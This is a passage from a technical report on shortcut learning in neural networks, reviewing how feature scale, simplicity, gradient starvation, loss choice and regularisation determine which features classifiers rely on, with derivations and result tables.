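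They also tested a kind of availability other than scale. In that experiment, both features had the same amplification, but the core feature first passed through a random nonlinear network, so a model had to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it. The networks relied more on the feature that was easier to recover. The experiment had only three runs per setting.

### The theory, and a tipping point at 1.24

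The paper's explanation uses the *neural tangent kernel*, a standard approximation for very wide networks. Such a network behaves as if it predicted each new case from its similarity to the training cases. The measure of similarity, called the kernel, depends on the network's architecture, and analysing it shows which functions of the input the network can learn. For a linear network, the kernel is the sum of the products of two cases' corresponding inputs. For a ReLU network, it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between the two cases.

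Hermann and colleagues ask how the learned predictions change if one feature's scale changes slightly. If the predictions are more sensitive to the feature with the larger scale, they count the network as biased towards availability. By this test a linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their scales, and a ReLU network is not. Write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two scales, and $\zeta_i$ for the sensitivity to feature $i$. The direction of the ReLU network's bias is then

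$$\text{sign}\big((|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2|)(a_1 - a_2)\big) = \text{sign}\big((a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)\big),$$

with +1 for a bias towards the larger-scale feature and −1 for a bias towards the smaller.

In short, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and class separation, $a_i\mu_i$. If the features are equally reliable, that is always the larger one. If the shortcut is less reliable, its scale has to make up for the difference. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut wins once the scale ratio exceeds

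$$\frac{\mu_c}{\mu_s} = \frac{1.282}{1.036} \approx 1.24.$$

The same calculation for other shortcuts, against a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9, gives:

| Shortcut's predictivity | Scale ratio at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.24 |
| 0.80 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 5.06 |

On this account, a feature that is barely better than guessing dominates a good one once its scale is only about five times as large. Differences of that size are common in raw data, where one column may be in dollars and another in years. But the table shows only the direction of the bias, not its size. The formula comes from the ninth derivative of a measure of how closely the predictions before and after rescaling agree, because the first eight derivatives are the same for both features. For a 10% change in scale, the ninth-order terms for the two features differ by less than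 a trillionth. The experiments that showed a clear bias used scale ratios such as 32 and 64, far above the tipping point.

The derivation also assumes that cases vary very little within each class, but the step from $\mu$ to predictivity assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the spread were close to zero, the classes would not overlap and both features would be right almost every time. Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by simulation, including one that replaced a quadratic formula in the derivation with the exact ReLU kernel, and the trend held. However, the standard deviation in those simulations was 0.01 and the smallest $\mu$ was 0.1, so even the weaker feature separated the classes almost perfectly. The figure of 1.24 is best read as an illustration of how scale trades off against reliability, not as a threshold for real data.

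### In what sense linear models are unbiased

The result for linear networks seems to contradict the cases earlier in the report in which scale changed a linear model. The paper's own appendix makes the puzzle sharper. It gives the linear network's predictor, which in terms of the hidden numbers is proportional to

$$a_s^2\mu_s z_s + a_c^2\mu_c z_c.$$

With equal predictivities and a scale ratio of 64, this predictor gives the shortcut 4,096 times the weight of the core feature, an extreme case of input-scale dominance. The theorem does not capture this dominance because a change of scale only multiplies the predictor by a constant, which does not affect the measure of agreement. Both features therefore have zero sensitivity, however unequal their weights are.

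The lopsided weights come from assuming almost no spread within a class. All the positive cases then sit at one point and all the negative cases at its mirror image, so the data vary in a single direction. This matches the earlier example with one observation and inputs of 100 and 1.

In the experimental data, by contrast, the two hidden numbers vary separately across 3,200 cases, so the data determine how much weight each should get, and the least-squares answer does not depend on scale. Linear models are unbiased in this sense unless training stops early, a penalty is applied or there are too few cases. The experiments stopped after 5,000 steps, which may be why the paper calls linear models only "relatively" unbiased.

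*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* criticises the assumption of small spread directly, calling it "somewhat risky" because real cases within a group differ a good deal. It analyses a linear network on data that fall into clusters, most of which agree with the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

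$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{v + \pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the cases, $m_k$ its centre's distance from zero and $v$ the average variance within clusters. Take $m_k = 2$ and $v = 1$. A cluster with 40% of the cases gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 10% gets 0.14. If $v$ is close to zero, both get 0.5. The spread that Hermann and colleagues assume away is exactly what lets the majority dominate here.

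The two papers' results conflict less than this suggests, because they compare the network with different things. The weights in the formula are the least-squares optimum for the training data, so a linear network that reaches them has no bias relative to the best linear model for those data, though it still fails when the minority clusters become common. The formula also gives no simple rule about scale, because once $\pi_k m_k^2$ is larger than $v$, moving a cluster's centre further out lowers its weight. Moving the centre also differs from changing units, since the spread within the cluster stays the same and the cluster becomes easier to tell apart.

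### Why standardising the columns would not cure it

The appendix describes the network, starting weights and training settings for the ReLU experiments, but mentions no rescaling of the input columns. Standardising them would help less than one might expect, because neither feature has its own column.

Column $j$ contains $\alpha_s w_{sj} z_s + \alpha_c w_{cj} z_c$. Dividing it by its standard deviation shrinks both terms by the same factor, so the shortcut's share of the column stays what it was. Where the two patterns have equal weight and the scale ratio is 64, the shortcut supplies 4,096/4,097 of the column's variance, or 99.98%, both before and after standardisation. (This ignores the correlation between the features and treats the hidden numbers as equally variable.)

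Standardisation helps somewhat because the random patterns differ. In a few columns the shortcut has almost no weight, so those columns mostly hold the core feature. They are tiny in the raw data, and standardisation makes them count as much as any other column. For a scale ratio of $R$, the core feature's average share of a column's variance is $1/(R+1)$, so with a ratio of 64, its share of the total variance rises from about one part in 4,097 to about one in 65. In terms of scale, the shortcut's advantage falls from a factor of 64 to about 8. The exact figure varies between draws of the patterns because it depends on a handful of columns, but it is still well above the theoretical tipping point.

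A bank could easily have data like this. Suppose it records 100 measures of account activity, each of which mainly reflects a customer's wealth and only slightly reflects how carefully the customer manages money. Even if every column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, almost all the variation in the table can still come from wealth. If wealth and care each had their own column, standardisation would give them the same scale.

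### Scale as area in pictures

In pictures, a larger area corresponds to a larger amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in each picture. The circle's colour depended on the shortcut value and the square's on the core value. They trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on pictures with circles up to five times larger than the squares. When the two colours were equally predictive, the shortcut bias grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times larger, the bias appeared even though the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

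This experiment followed up Wolff and Wolff's *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), which used ten simple features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class in their training data was a pair of features that always appeared together, such as a plus sign with a blue circle. After training, they showed the network pictures that combined features from different classes and counted how often it chose each feature's class. They repeated this for all 45 pairs, spread over nine data sets, and averaged the results over five training runs.

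Wolff and Wolff found that the more pixels a feature occupied, the more often models preferred it. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. After accounting for size, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture. They also normalised each colour channel in the usual way, so this is direct evidence that a standard normalisation leaves such an imbalance in place. Channel normalisation rescales every pixel in a channel by the same factor, so it cannot make a small object count for as much as a large one.

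Other experiments in the same paper made features noisier while keeping their size constant. The network chose the blue circle less often when its hue varied randomly or when it was missing from some of its class's training pictures. Shifting its hue towards green weakened the preference for both the blue and the green circle. The result for random hue variation qualifies the idea that models favour features that vary more, because variation within a class made the network favour the feature less. The theory by Hermann and colleagues makes a similar distinction, since the relevant quantity is scale times the distance between the classes.

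Wolff and Wolff sum this up as signal minus noise, with the pixel count as the signal. The terms have no common unit, so the formula is closer to a slogan than to a predictive model. They also apply the idea to a well-known finding by Geirhos and others from 2019, that image networks classify by texture where people go by shape. The test pictures for that finding combine one object's shape with another's texture, and the texture covers the whole picture, background included. Wolff and Wolff repeated the test on a network trained on ordinary photographs:

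| Test pictures | Decisions by shape | Decisions by texture | Pictures classified by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 78.6% | 65.8% |
| Background removed | 66.3% | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Background removed, object at half size | 87.7% | 12.3% | 57.1% |

Every row used the same network and only the test pictures changed, so a measured preference for texture can partly reflect how much texture the experimenter put in the pictures.

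Hermann and colleagues also tested a network on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the kind of bird was the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.99. As the background became more predictive, the network got better at pictures where bird and background agreed and worse at pictures where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than an optimal classifier would show. Making the birds larger, removing parts of the background, blurring it or adding noise to it all improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures. These photographs were also normalised. This experiment separates scale from reliability less cleanly than the artificial data does, because a blurred or noisy background is also harder to identify as land or water.

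### Equally useful cues that networks still rank

Scale cannot fully explain a network's preferences. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation always changed together, so that any one of these cues gave the right answer every time. They then tested each network on all combinations of the four to find which cue it had learned.

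Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points, and all three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer followed colour almost perfectly and were at chance, 33%, on the other cues. A ResNet also picked up size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the predictive cues, the networks relied most on size. The preferences were weaker on photographs of faces labelled by ethnicity, gender and age, but the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. The researchers warn that a network may therefore come to rely on a protected characteristic even when a less sensitive cue would work equally well.

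They explain the order by complexity. For each cue, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn the labels with less than 1% error on the training set:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The order matches the networks' preferences. According to the theory the researchers draw on, far more settings of a network's coefficients correspond to simple functions than to complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. As evidence, they started training from coefficients near a solution that used shape, size or orientation. The further the starting point was from that solution, the more the networks tended to drift back to colour. Networks that started near a colour solution kept using colour.

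This result conflicts with Wolff and Wolff's finding of no preference for colour, but the two experiments define the cues differently. Wolff and Wolff gave each feature its own object and compared objects by area. In the pictures by Scimeca and colleagues, all four cues belong to the same object. A change of colour alters every pixel of that object, whereas a small rotation mostly alters pixels near its edge. Colour may thus have been the largest signal as well as the simplest, so the experiment cannot show whether size or simplicity explains the preference for it. Testing this would require pictures in which a complex cue changes more pixels than a simple one.

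*Sometimes less is more* comes close to such a test, but uses strings of bits instead of pictures. Each of its features is a *parity*, meaning that the right answer depends on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, and the network must learn which bits matter. All bits have the same scale. Longer strings occupy more columns but are *harder* to learn, so here complexity outweighs the number of columns. Transformers coped better with unreliable features but struggled with complex ones, while plain feed-forward networks had the opposite strengths and kept improving with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

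### Later tests

None of the follow-up studies described here repeats the original experiment, which set a scale factor against predictivity on numerical columns, but several test parts of the account. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measures availability by how well a set of labels lines up with the functions that a network learns fastest. In pictures of digits with a corner patch that usually indicated the correct label, this measure rose as the patch grew from one pixel to a 7 by 7 square. The same study trained a ResNet-18 on the bird photographs and on portraits of celebrities, and found that shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct ones. The researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the network's answers unsurprisingly matched them, and the informative result is the labels' higher availability.

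*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) supports the idea that the activation function influences which feature a network relies on. Each image in the experiment showed a handwritten digit next to a photograph of an object, and either half was enough to give the answer. Networks with ReLU relied mostly on the digit, the simpler of the two. The researchers then learned two new activation functions, one that shifted the preference towards the digit and one that shifted it towards the photograph. With enough training, however, the networks came to rely mainly on the digit again.

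Noise in the inputs gives scale another way to matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* analyses the matrix of similarities between training cases when random noise of strength $\sigma$ is added to a pattern of strength $\beta$. If $\beta$ is no larger than $\sigma$, the corresponding direction in the noisy matrix is practically unrelated to the true pattern. If $\beta$ is larger, the squared overlap between the two approaches

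$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

A pattern twice as strong as the noise keeps an overlap of 0.75, and one ten times as strong keeps 0.99. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* also reports that, in an experiment with coloured digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 made the networks rely more on colour, and smaller training batches made them rely on it less. The data by Hermann and colleagues contain no such noise, because all the variation in the 100 columns comes from the two hidden numbers. When measurement noise has a fixed size, a feature with a small scale is less reliable as well as less available, so even an optimal classifier should give it less weight.

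Reliability may matter more than ease of extraction early in training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) added textures to pictures of digits and objects, and varied how well the texture predicted the answer early on. Networks that first saw a highly predictive texture often failed later, when texture and object conflicted, while networks that first saw an equally visible but less predictive texture did better. Degrading the pictures did not reliably help as long as the texture still predicted the answer. Further training on data with a strong shortcut could quickly undo the benefit of starting with a less predictive texture.

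## How an attribute learned early keeps others from being learned

Networks often rely on a feature with a large scale even when another feature is more reliable, as the amplification experiments showed. One argument for how this happens, and why it leads to failure, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns the feature with the larger scale first.
2. Once that feature explains most training cases, little error remains from which the model could learn other features.
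3. The larger-scale feature is less reliable in new conditions.
4. The model therefore fails in new conditions.

Each premise holds in some settings and fails in others, and the second needs an extra condition before its effect lasts.

### Which feature comes first

In linear regression, the first premise follows from the earlier calculation of learning speeds. In a nonlinear network, the shape of the relationship between a feature and the answer also matters, and sometimes it alone determines the outcome.

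In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A *linear* feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. With a *slab* feature, the class alternates as the feature's value increases. In the three-slab version, one class lies at 0 and the other at either −1 or 1. Shah and colleagues proved that when both features predict perfectly, a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, relies almost entirely on the linear feature, even if the gap between the classes is much smaller along that feature. A likely reason is that the slab feature averages zero in both classes, so early in training, changing its coefficient does not, on average, lower the loss.

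In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, a linear feature predicted the label correctly in 95% of cases, while seven-slab features predicted it every time. The networks scored about 95% on test data, and fell to chance when the linear feature was scrambled. When the linear feature was removed, the same networks learned the slab features and scored 100%. The experiment did not vary scale, so it shows that networks can learn a simpler feature over a more accurate one of similar size, but not how large a difference in scale simplicity can outweigh.

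The choice of optimiser also affects which attributes a network learns. In their theoretical analysis of Adam, Vasudeva and colleagues consider two classes of points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. All three clusters have the same spread. Gradient descent produces a network that uses only the horizontal coordinate. A simplified Adam, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component, produces a network that uses both coordinates and so makes fewer errors under some conditions.

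The proof also shows that a model can neglect a feature without the mechanism in the second premise. It uses a loss whose slope is the same for every case, however well the model already predicts that case, so the error signal never weakens. Gradient descent still ignored the vertical coordinate.

### How little error is left

Most classifiers train on *cross-entropy* loss. For an answer $y$ of +1 or −1 and a model output $f$, the loss is

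$$\log(1 + e^{-yf}).$$

The product $yf$ is the case's *margin*, which is positive when the model is right. We call the size of the slope, $1/(1+e^{yf})$, the case's *error signal*. It measures how strongly the case still changes the coefficients, and it falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to about 0.01 at a margin of 4.6.

Suppose a linear model has two input columns. The shortcut column holds 10 or −10, and its sign matches the answer in 90% of cases. The core column holds 1 or −1, and its sign always matches. Training starts with both coefficients at zero. At first, the shortcut column's contribution to the output grows 80 times as fast as the core column's. The shortcut's contribution levels off at about 2.2, where the model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%, which is how often that answer is right.

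The error signal is now 0.1 in each case where the shortcut is right and 0.9 in each case where it is wrong. The average is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, so the core feature learns at 36% of its initial speed. For a shortcut that is right with probability $p$, the average is $2p(1-p)$:

| Shortcut is right in | Error signal left for the core feature | Share of the initial signal |
|---|---|---|
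| 90% of cases | 0.18 | 36% |
| 99% of cases | 0.020 | 4% |
| 99.9% of cases | 0.0020 | 0.4% |

This effect is called *gradient starvation*. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formalised it in *Gradient Starvation* for networks trained with cross-entropy. By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two overlapping features of unequal strength. Their proof uses the wide-network approximation and weight decay, a penalty on squared coefficients. In a linear model, a feature's strength grows with its scale and with the number of cases that carry it.

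Without the penalty, the starvation in the two-column example is only temporary. The cases where the shortcut is wrong keep producing a strong error signal that only the core column can reduce, so the core coefficient keeps growing while the shortcut's contribution falls from 2.2 towards 1.1. The shortcut stays dominant only if training stops early, a penalty limits the core coefficient, or the model can fit the exceptions some other way.

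A nonlinear example suggests that starvation can be harder to fix than this. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane that only a curved boundary could separate, and it learned to use both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and left a very narrow gap between its boundary and the data. Longer training, Adam, weight decay and several other standard measures did not restore the curved boundary.

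*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) proposes that the units within a network compete in a similar way. All of them respond to the same remaining error, and those that happen to match the target best grow fastest. As they reduce the error, the other units receive a weaker signal, and weight decay comes to dominate them. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) tracked gradients in models that combine different kinds of data about products in a network. The dominant kind of data quickly reduced the shared error, and the gradients for the weaker, visual part of the model then shrank. Giving each part its own auxiliary objective kept the visual part learning.

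### Penalising the output instead of the coefficients

To counter starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the model's output:

$$\log(1 + e^{-yf}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}f^2.$$

With the penalty, the loss is lowest at a certain margin, beyond which the penalty rises faster than the cross-entropy falls. This margin is the same for every case. In the two-column example, the shortcut adds to the margin in cases where it is right and subtracts from it in cases where it is wrong. The margins can therefore be equal only if the shortcut's coefficient is zero, so spectral decoupling removes the shortcut from that model.

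The results are less clear-cut in real networks. In one experiment, a network had to tell low digits from high ones in coloured pictures. The researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the examples, so even a perfect reading of the digit gave the right answer only 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label correctly in 80% to 90% of the training cases but only 10% of the test cases. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey pictures. However, the researchers used the test conditions to choose the strength of the spectral decoupling penalty, which they point out is not possible in general.

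A second test used portraits of celebrities, labelled by hair colour. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Spectral decoupling raised the lowest accuracy of any group from 40.4% to 83.2%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the method had four settings to tune.

The digit experiment also shows a gap between the second premise and the conclusion. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colours, both the ordinary network and the one with spectral decoupling followed colour and were right 9.4% of the time, so both had learned the shortcut. The network with spectral decoupling was less confident about colour, so the digit could outweigh it when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that learning a shortcut is not itself the problem if the model also goes on to learn the core feature.

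### Fitting the exceptions with noise

A model might also use noise to fit the cases where the shortcut is wrong, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their main example adds 298 columns of random numbers to the two-column task above. They trained a linear model on 1,000 cases and tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training case correctly but fewer than 40% of the test cases, even though the core column alone is enough to classify every case in both sets correctly.

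When a linear model can classify all its training cases, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the *max-margin* solution, the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training case a margin of at least 1. A model that uses only the core column needs a coefficient of 1, so its sum of squares is 1. The shortcut column has values ten times as large, so a coefficient of 0.1 gives the cases that follow the shortcut a margin of 1, with a sum of squares of only 0.01. The exceptions then have a margin of −1, which the model must raise by 2 to reach the required 1.

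With enough noise columns, each exception has a nearly unique pattern of random numbers that the model can memorise. Memorising ten exceptions with 1,000 noise columns takes weights whose squares sum to roughly $4 \times 10/1{,}000 = 0.04$. Adding the shortcut's weight brings the sum to about 0.05, compared with 1 for the core feature. Memorising the exceptions also slightly changes the model's outputs for the other cases, and correcting for that raises the sum, but it stays far below 1. The memorised patterns don't recur in new data, so the model gets most new exceptions wrong.

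Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut outweighs the core feature if there are few exceptions, many noise columns and a large enough scale factor on the shortcut. The result can hold even with fewer columns than training cases, unlike the earlier example in which many solutions fitted a single observation. They present the result as a defect of cross-entropy, but it also depends on the shortcut's scale. If an analyst standardised the shortcut column, it would need as much weight per unit of margin as the core column, which has the advantage of being right every time. The theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes a scale factor above 1. Column-by-column normalisation can therefore help here, because each feature has its own column.

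Their remedy is to make all margins similar. When there are more cases than columns, they prove that a linear model with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature in this task. They tested four losses that encourage equal margins, one of which is spectral decoupling. The table gives its accuracy on the worst-served group, averaged over two runs, for the celebrity portraits, the bird photographs from the previous section and a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not:

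| Training method and tuning | Portraits | Birds | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned with group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, tuned without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, tuned without group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Group labels, which tell the analyst which validation cases contain the shortcut, are often missing in practice. The gains are consistent, though the gain on portraits is much smaller than the 43 points Pezeshki and colleagues reported, and most of the difference comes from the baseline. In the later study, results from ordinary training varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, so the earlier comparison probably overstated what spectral decoupling adds to a well-tuned network.

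Puli and colleagues also dispute the starvation explanation. Spectral decoupling works on their linear task, but the task violates an assumption behind the starvation theorem, so the theorem cannot explain why the method works there. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages of training. Starvation slows the learning of the core feature early on, and the preference for small coefficients determines which solution a long training run reaches.

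### Many cases or large values

An analysis at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 found that equal margins are not a complete cure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, whose formula for clustered data appeared in the previous section, breaks a network's output into functions that it learns at different speeds. With squared error, the error along function $k$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}$ over time $t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another, a linear network has

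$$\lambda_k = v + \pi_k m_k^2,$$

where, as before, $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the cases, $m_k$ the distance of its centre from zero and $v$ the variance within clusters. With $m_k = 2$ and $v = 1$, a cluster with 40% of the cases has a $\lambda$ of 2.6 and one with 10% has a $\lambda$ of 1.4, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction almost twice as fast. By the earlier formula, the larger cluster also keeps more influence after training. If most cases contain the shortcut, it therefore comes first and counts for more in the end. In small convolutional networks, the fastest-learned functions likewise responded to the background of the bird photographs, and to facial edges or the background in the portraits.

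Controlling the margin does not stop the network from favouring larger clusters. As the penalty in spectral decoupling grows very strong, the relative weights approach those of a network trained with squared error, which already favour larger clusters. In a test with four clusters, adding the penalty to cross-entropy moved the boundary to where squared error had put it, while adding it to squared error changed nothing.

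Least squares explains both this result and the seemingly contradictory one by Puli and colleagues. In their task the core column equals the answer exactly, so least squares uses only that column. In the clustered data every direction contains some spread, so no linear model can give all cases equal margins, and the best compromise favours the majority. Margin control should remove a shortcut when some other feature fits every case exactly, which is rare outside artificial data.

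The imbalance in this analysis is in the *number* of cases, since the paper assumes that the cluster centres lie at comparable distances from zero. Number and scale both affect learning speed. In the formula for $\lambda_k$, doubling a cluster's distance from zero has the same effect as quadrupling its share of the cases. After training, however, least squares compensates exactly for a change of units but not for a majority, because the majority accounts for most of the error. Standardising a column therefore doesn't correct an imbalance in the number of cases, nor does collecting more exceptions correct a difference in scale.

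A cluster's effect on the output is its weight times its distance, which equals $\pi_k m_k^2/(v + \pi_k m_k^2)$ and keeps rising with distance. For the cluster with 10% of the cases, it rises from 0.29 at a distance of 2 to 0.91 at a distance of 10. The paper looks only at the weight, and treats its fall at large distances as a loss of influence.

### When more data or more imbalance helps

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict that more data of the same kind often helps a model learn features that an early shortcut had kept it from learning. They treat learning as compression. Describing a model takes a fixed number of bits, and correcting its predictions takes some more for each training case. The learner is assumed to pick the model with the lowest total.

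Suppose a shortcut model takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per case, while a model based on the core feature takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 bits per case. The shortcut model gives the shorter total description up to $900/0.4 = 2{,}250$ cases, and the core model does beyond that. With still more data, the learner can abandon the core feature for a complicated but unreliable cue if that cue improves predictions slightly further, because the bits saved across all cases eventually exceed the extra bits needed to describe the cue.

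Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with two unreliable cues, a colour and a set of small watermarks that the network had to memorise. As the data grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape and, in a second setting, from digit shape to watermarks. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though the real switches were more gradual than predicted. The prediction requires measuring how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature alone, so it explains the competition between features better than why one of them is easy to learn. It also offers no help against a shortcut that is simpler than the core feature and just as accurate on the training data, because no amount of such data favours the core feature.

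Greater imbalance can help too, according to Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They gave small transformers five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and asked whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often it agreed with the right answer in training and ran each setting 30 times. A run counted as a success if, at any checkpoint, the model correctly answered all 2,048 test cases in which the shortcut was wrong:

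| Transformer | Shortcut right in 50% of cases | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

With a 90% shortcut, all the models quickly learned the shortcut. The one-layer models almost always kept relying on it, while most runs of the two-layer models later found the sum. Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut cases stop contributing once the model answers them confidently, so the exceptions drive further training. In the trapped model with one layer and one head, the gradient from the exceptions was about nine times as large as the gradient from the other cases, which matches the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1 between individual cases in the two-column example. In the two-layer, two-head models, it was about 17 times as large on average.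 So the loss of error signal that hinders learning of the core feature also leaves most of the remaining signal in the exceptions, and a model with enough capacity may be able to use that signal to learn the feature.

The finding has several limits. At 50%, the largest number doesn't help predict the answer, so models that fail there have failed to learn a hard rule rather than relied on a shortcut. Success was also often brief. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs with two layers and two heads succeeded at 90%, but 15 of them later fell back. On one of the study's four tasks, a one-layer model did better than every two-layer model. The evidence for the mechanism is correlational. The imbalance is again in how many examples the shortcut gets right, so an experiment that made the shortcut's values larger without making it right more often could turn out differently.

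### Large features that stay reliable

A large scale doesn't make a feature unreliable, so the third premise has to come from knowledge of the data. If the feature stays reliable, learning it first is harmless or even useful. Pezeshki and colleagues note that when the dominant feature remains valid, starvation can protect a model from overfitting by keeping it from learning weaker features that may be accidental. The earlier bright-pixel experiment is consistent with this, since plain gradient descent did best when the digit was the stronger signal.

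Learning an unreliable shortcut early harms a model's performance in new conditions only if the shortcut outweighs the core feature when the two disagree and such cases are common enough in those conditions to matter.

### What a penalty can do about a shortcut

Analysts often add a penalty on the coefficients in the hope of removing shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, derive conditions under which this succeeds. In the simplest case, two attributes $C$ and $U$ cause the outcome, and in the training data the shortcut is a mixture of them:

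$$S = \delta_c C + \delta_u U.$$

A model can then replace one unit of the shortcut's coefficient with $\delta_c$ units of $C$'s and $\delta_u$ units of $U$'s without changing any prediction on the training data. The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients when effects are positive, so it removes the shortcut if $\delta_c + \delta_u \le 1$. Recording the shortcut in a unit ten times smaller makes its values and both $\delta$s ten times larger, which can push the sum of the $\delta$s above 1.

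Hong and colleagues write that standardising every column makes the two $\delta$s sum to 1, so that the lasso would succeed. That is a mistake unless $C$ and $U$ are perfectly correlated or one of the $\delta$s is zero. If $C$ and $U$ are uncorrelated, standardising makes the *squares* sum to 1. With equal $\delta$s, each is then 0.71 and their sum is 1.41, so the lasso prefers the shortcut. The following figures come from solving this case for the outcome $C + U$, with a weak penalty on all three coefficients:

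| Shortcut's scale relative to $C$ and $U$ | Share of the prediction that uses the shortcut: lasso | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 99% |

Putting all columns on the same scale therefore does not ensure that a model learns the core attributes. A shortcut that combines two causes in one column can replace both at a lower penalty, so the lasso tends to select it over the two separate columns. Ridge regression spreads the weight across the columns, so it never removes the shortcut entirely. Shrinking the shortcut's column would work, but the analyst would already have to know which column it was.

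Hong and colleagues' experiments fit these figures better than their remark about standardising does. They used standardised inputs and did not penalise attributes that experts already knew to be causes. When the shortcut correlated only with those known causes, every penalty they tried removed it from a linear model, though not from a small neural network. When it also correlated with causes that the experts had not identified, the lasso put all the weight on the shortcut, and ridge regression put only part of it there. The one method that still worked was a ridge penalty that is heavier for attributes with a smaller estimated effect on the outcome. But in that experiment the researchers had set the shortcut's estimated effect to 0.001 and all the others to 1, so they had in effect specified which attribute to drop.

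## Differences between pooled data sources that survive normalisation

When a bank buys a competitor, it may train one model on the customers of both. Say that the two banks are equally large, and that a column such as account balance has the average $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$ at the first bank and $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ at the second. The average over all customers lies halfway between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The average squared distance from it is therefore each bank's own variance plus the square of half the difference, which gives

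$$\text{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2} + \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{4}.$$

The second term comes from the difference between the two banks' averages. If both variances are 1 and the averages differ by 6, the pooled variance is 1 + 9 = 10, and 90% of it reflects only which bank the data came from.

Standardising the pooled column divides every value by $\sqrt{10}$. The variance within each bank falls to 0.1 and the part due to the disparity falls to 0.9, so the disparity still accounts for 90% of the total. A different centre or scale factor would not change this share, because it would apply equally to both banks' customers. The column now has a variance of 1, like any other standardised column, but the standard deviation within each bank is only about 0.32, compared with 1 in a standardised column without a disparity.

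A disparity between banks usually affects more than one column. If 100 standardised columns have the same disparity and otherwise vary independently, gradient descent can learn along the direction that separates the banks about 90 times as fast as from an unrelated column. The 100 near-identical balances described earlier have a similar effect.

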